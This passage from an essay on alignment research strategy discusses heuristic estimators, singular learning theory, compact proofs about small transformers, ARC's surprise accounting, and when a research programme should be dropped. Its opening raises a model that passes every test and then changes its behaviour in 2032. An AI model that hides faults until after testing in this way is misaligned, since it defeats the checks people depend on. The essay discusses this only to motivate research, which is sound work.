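Heuristic arguments are harder to check for a trained network than for a gas. Training may leave correlations in the weights that never show up in tests, and nobody can confirm by sampling that a catastrophe has probability 10⁻¹⁸. Developers could test a heuristic estimator on failures common enough to observe, such as those that occur one time in a thousand and then one in a million. Accurate estimates for these would support the estimates for rarer failures only if the rarer failures have the same causes. A model that changes its behaviour in 2032 would pass every such test before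 then. Alignment researchers can therefore reasonably use informal methods on faults that testing can reveal, but they need something closer to a theory for hidden faults.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of learning agents, defends theory in a similar way. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, had asked why people can make a sandwich in an unfamiliar situation without any theory but supposedly cannot reason informally about AI risk. Kosoy answered that making sandwiches resembles tasks humans evolved to do, depends on human tastes, and does little harm when it goes wrong. Reasoning about advanced AI, in Kosoy's view, involves unfamiliar kinds of mind, and a mistake could do too much harm to allow a second try. Kosoy argued that mathematics lets people draw conclusions from fewer observations and makes their reasoning visible, so others can find the errors.

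Kosoy admits that deep learning advanced mainly by trial and error, with only modest help from theory. Kosoy also argues that mathematics is the right language for judging which hypotheses are simple. Goodman's objection to Carnap, that simplicity depends on the language one chooses, applies to this claim, and Kosoy acknowledges that there is no single mathematical language. The argument from the harm mistakes can do does not depend on this claim and is the stronger of the two.

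Vaintrob thinks alignment theorists should start from real systems and look for mathematics that suits them. His example is the theory of phase transitions. Physicists noticed that very different materials behave alike near a transition, and Lev Landau and others then worked out which systems share this behaviour. He doubts that they would have got far by analysing every conceivable magnet.

Some alignment theorists avoid making assumptions about real networks because training might violate them. Vaintrob replies that this risk depends on the assumption. If a theory requires some quantity to be exactly zero, the slightest change to the network breaks it. Other assumptions hold under any sufficiently small change, so training could violate them only by changing the network substantially. He expects mathematics based on these assumptions to be more useful than mathematics that assumes nothing.

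Several of the historical cases fit this advice. Schwartz proved that distributions have no general product that keeps the ordinary rules, but Hairer found one for the distributions that arise in particular equations. Lanford likewise justified independence for a dilute gas that starts in a random state. Frege and Turing instead began with whole kinds of reasoning, but they had plenty of agreed examples. Hilton replied to Vaintrob that ARC was already studying small trained networks to learn from applying its ideas, so the two differ mainly over how much of the work should start with such networks.

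### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory is a useful comparison because it already has theorems about learning. Sumio Watanabe developed it from the late 1990s for models, such as neural networks, in which many different weight settings produce the same behaviour.

Watanabe's theorems concern Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner starts with a probability distribution over all possible weights and updates it with each example. Let V(ε) be the starting probability of weights whose average error is within ε of the minimum. For small ε,

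V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (ln 1/ε)^{m−1}

where c and m are constants. The number λ is the learning coefficient, and a smaller λ means that more of the weights are nearly optimal. Take two weights, a and b, each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. If the error is a² + b², then λ is 1, and the chance of an error below one in a million is about 0.0000008. If the error is a²b², then λ is 1/2, and the chance is about 0.008, or 10,000 times higher, because the error is small whenever either weight is close to zero.

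Under suitable conditions, Watanabe proved that after n examples the learner favours the region of weights with the smallest value of roughly

nL + λ ln n

where L is the lowest average error in that region. Suppose one region has a lower error by 0.01 but a learning coefficient that is higher by 5. The learner prefers the other region until 0.01n exceeds 5 ln n, at about 4,200 examples, and then switches. Some researchers think that similar switches explain why networks sometimes gain abilities suddenly during training.

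Ordinary training adjusts a single setting of the weights step by step rather than keeping a distribution over weights, so applying Watanabe's formula to it requires the partly heuristic assumption that training favours the same regions as a Bayesian learner. Researchers estimate a local learning coefficient by sampling weights close to the trained ones. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists as an open question whether this coefficient can predict changes in a model's abilities or honesty. It also includes the question of whether susceptibilities, which measure how a model responds to small changes in its data, could be used to work out what training would produce a chosen behaviour.

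The signs of tractability are good for the Bayesian theory and weaker for its use in alignment. Researchers have no agreed exact statement about ordinary training to prove, much as they had none for Boltzmann's equation before 1958. They can check their estimates against exact learning coefficients for deep linear networks, but these networks can only compute linear functions, so they may lack the features that determine the result for general networks. The programme is therefore a method that still needs grounding, though it starts from mature mathematics. Watanabe relied on Heisuke Hironaka's 1964 theorem about singularities, as Kac had relied on Wiener's measure.

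### Compact proofs of model performance

A stricter programme is to prove facts about particular trained networks. Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others trained a small transformer to find the largest number in a short list, then proved several lower bounds on its accuracy. A brute-force proof requires running the network on every possible list. This gives the exact accuracy but takes vᵏ runs for lists of k numbers with v possible values each. The shortest proof establishes only that the accuracy is at least zero. For the proofs in between, the researchers used what they had learned about the network's internal structure to replace some of the checking.

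*Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), draws two lessons from these results. Shorter proofs show more understanding, since a proof can skip cases only by using the reason they all come out the same way. But the bounds get looser as the proofs get shorter. A proof must bound the worst-case error from every way in which parts of the network might interfere with one another, including interactions that hardly matter, even if the errors mostly cancel in practice. ARC therefore considers guarantees of this kind unworkable for large networks.

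Compact proofs have an exact target, and a computer can check both the proof and the network's measured accuracy. The source of the difficulty is also known, which suggests a weaker assumption to try next. While visiting ARC, Gabriel Wu analysed the same network but estimated the error terms instead of bounding them. His estimates came much closer to the network's true accuracy than the proved bounds did, but they come with no guarantee.

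ARC formed its view in 2024, before AI could write proofs millions of lines long. AI will make compact proofs easier to find and longer ones practical. But AI can't help if every short proof gives a loose bound, and a brute-force proof for a language model would still have far too many cases. The small transformer may therefore be a misleading special case.

The work also led ARC to a way of comparing explanations, called surprise accounting. It adds the information needed to state an explanation to the surprise that remains once one has it. ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs that always outputs TRUE:

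- With no explanation, each of the 256 possible inputs is a separate coincidence with probability 1/2, so the total is 256 bits.
- Noticing that the last gate is an OR costs 1 bit. An OR gate outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time on random inputs, so the remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(4/3), or about 106 bits. The total is 107.
- Noticing that the two halves of the circuit are exact opposites costs another 22 bits. One half must then be TRUE, so no surprise remains, and the total is 23.

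The best explanation here is a proof, but the method can also score explanations that are not proofs. Its results match people's judgement in this example, as a good definition should. The example does not show how to count bits for a network with billions of weights, or how to find the explanation.

### Dividing human effort

If AI will soon solve well-stated problems cheaply, people should hesitate before spending a year on one. Hilton expects AI to surpass humans at purely formal problems before the end of the decade. Hilton and colleagues regret the person-year they spent on the conjecture that an OpenAI model refuted. A programme could reduce the risk of repeating this by giving an AI system a fixed budget to refute a conjecture before assigning people to prove it.

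Working on formal problems can also improve the definitions, so people need not work only on definitions. Winer reports that technical progress has clarified ARC's general ideas, and that ARC still learns important lessons from each estimator for a new kind of system. Parisi found out what his formula meant only after years of calculating with it. A formal problem is still worth a person's time if working on it is likely to improve the definitions, but much less so if the programme needs only the answer.

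People also have to work to understand AI's answers. ARC's researchers published a short summary of the counterexample by another AI model instead of writing it up properly. This was sensible for a line of research they were about to drop, but a definition at the centre of a safety method would need much closer study.

Stating the right problem is also hard. Hilton explains that a contest about trained networks would be difficult to design, because entrants could use a lot of computing in advance to fit a formula to many similar networks, and might then win without explaining anything. Turning an aim into a problem whose solution achieves that aim is probably the best use of people's time for now.

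### When a programme should stop

Slow progress alone is weak evidence that a problem is insoluble, as the history of Boltzmann's equation shows. But alignment researchers have a deadline that Boltzmann's successors did not. They should stop a programme that is unlikely to succeed in time, even if someone might eventually finish it.

Researchers can decide in advance which results would change their minds. Winer calls continued failure to find good toy examples of structure a red flag, but gives no date. As an invented example, suppose ARC's plan has a 10 percent chance of working, and that a good toy example would appear within a year with probability 60 percent if the plan can work and 10 percent if it can't. A year without one would lower the plan's chance to about 5 percent, and a second such year to about 2 percent. Finding one in the first year would raise it to 40 percent. If researchers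 wrote down their actual estimates beforehand, it would be harder to explain a failure away afterwards.

A suitable test is whether one method can explain several different networks, each trained on a different algorithmic task. Matolcsi wrote that such a method would greatly surprise him and give him hope for larger networks. ARC now holds that everything in a purely computational system has an explanation, so it could not blame a failure on facts about the outside world. The networks could be tiny. ARC has published a collection of uninterpreted models with fewer than 1,500 parameters, and Hilton has called progress "fairly marginal" on a challenge that apparently concerns these models.

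The Hadamard conjecture in pure mathematics also tests ARC's belief that everything has a short explanation. The conjecture is that for every n divisible by 4, there is an n × n table of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. If pairs of rows are presumed independent, even with a correction for divisibility by 4, such tables should stop appearing once n passes about 40. Yet people have constructed one for every multiple of 4 below 668. Matolcsi reported in 2025 that ARC could find no simple argument for the conjecture, although mathematicians overwhelmingly expect it to be true. A proof that came without a short explanation would count only slightly against ARC's belief, since someone might find the explanation later.

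A line of work should end at once when a theorem rules out the whole approach, as Schwartz's did for a general product of distributions, or when a counterexample still holds after every natural repair. ARC stopped giving priority to its formal test after finding something close to such a counterexample.

A programme can also change its goal without proof that the goal is impossible. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely because it judged that its time was better spent on other work. The team now works directly on safety problems and measures its progress with experiments. ARC's case for continuing rests on the opposite judgement, that few other projects would help if current methods fail. That case weakens with each year that ARC cannot explain even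 a small trained network, and it would also weaken if another approach began to succeed where current methods fail.
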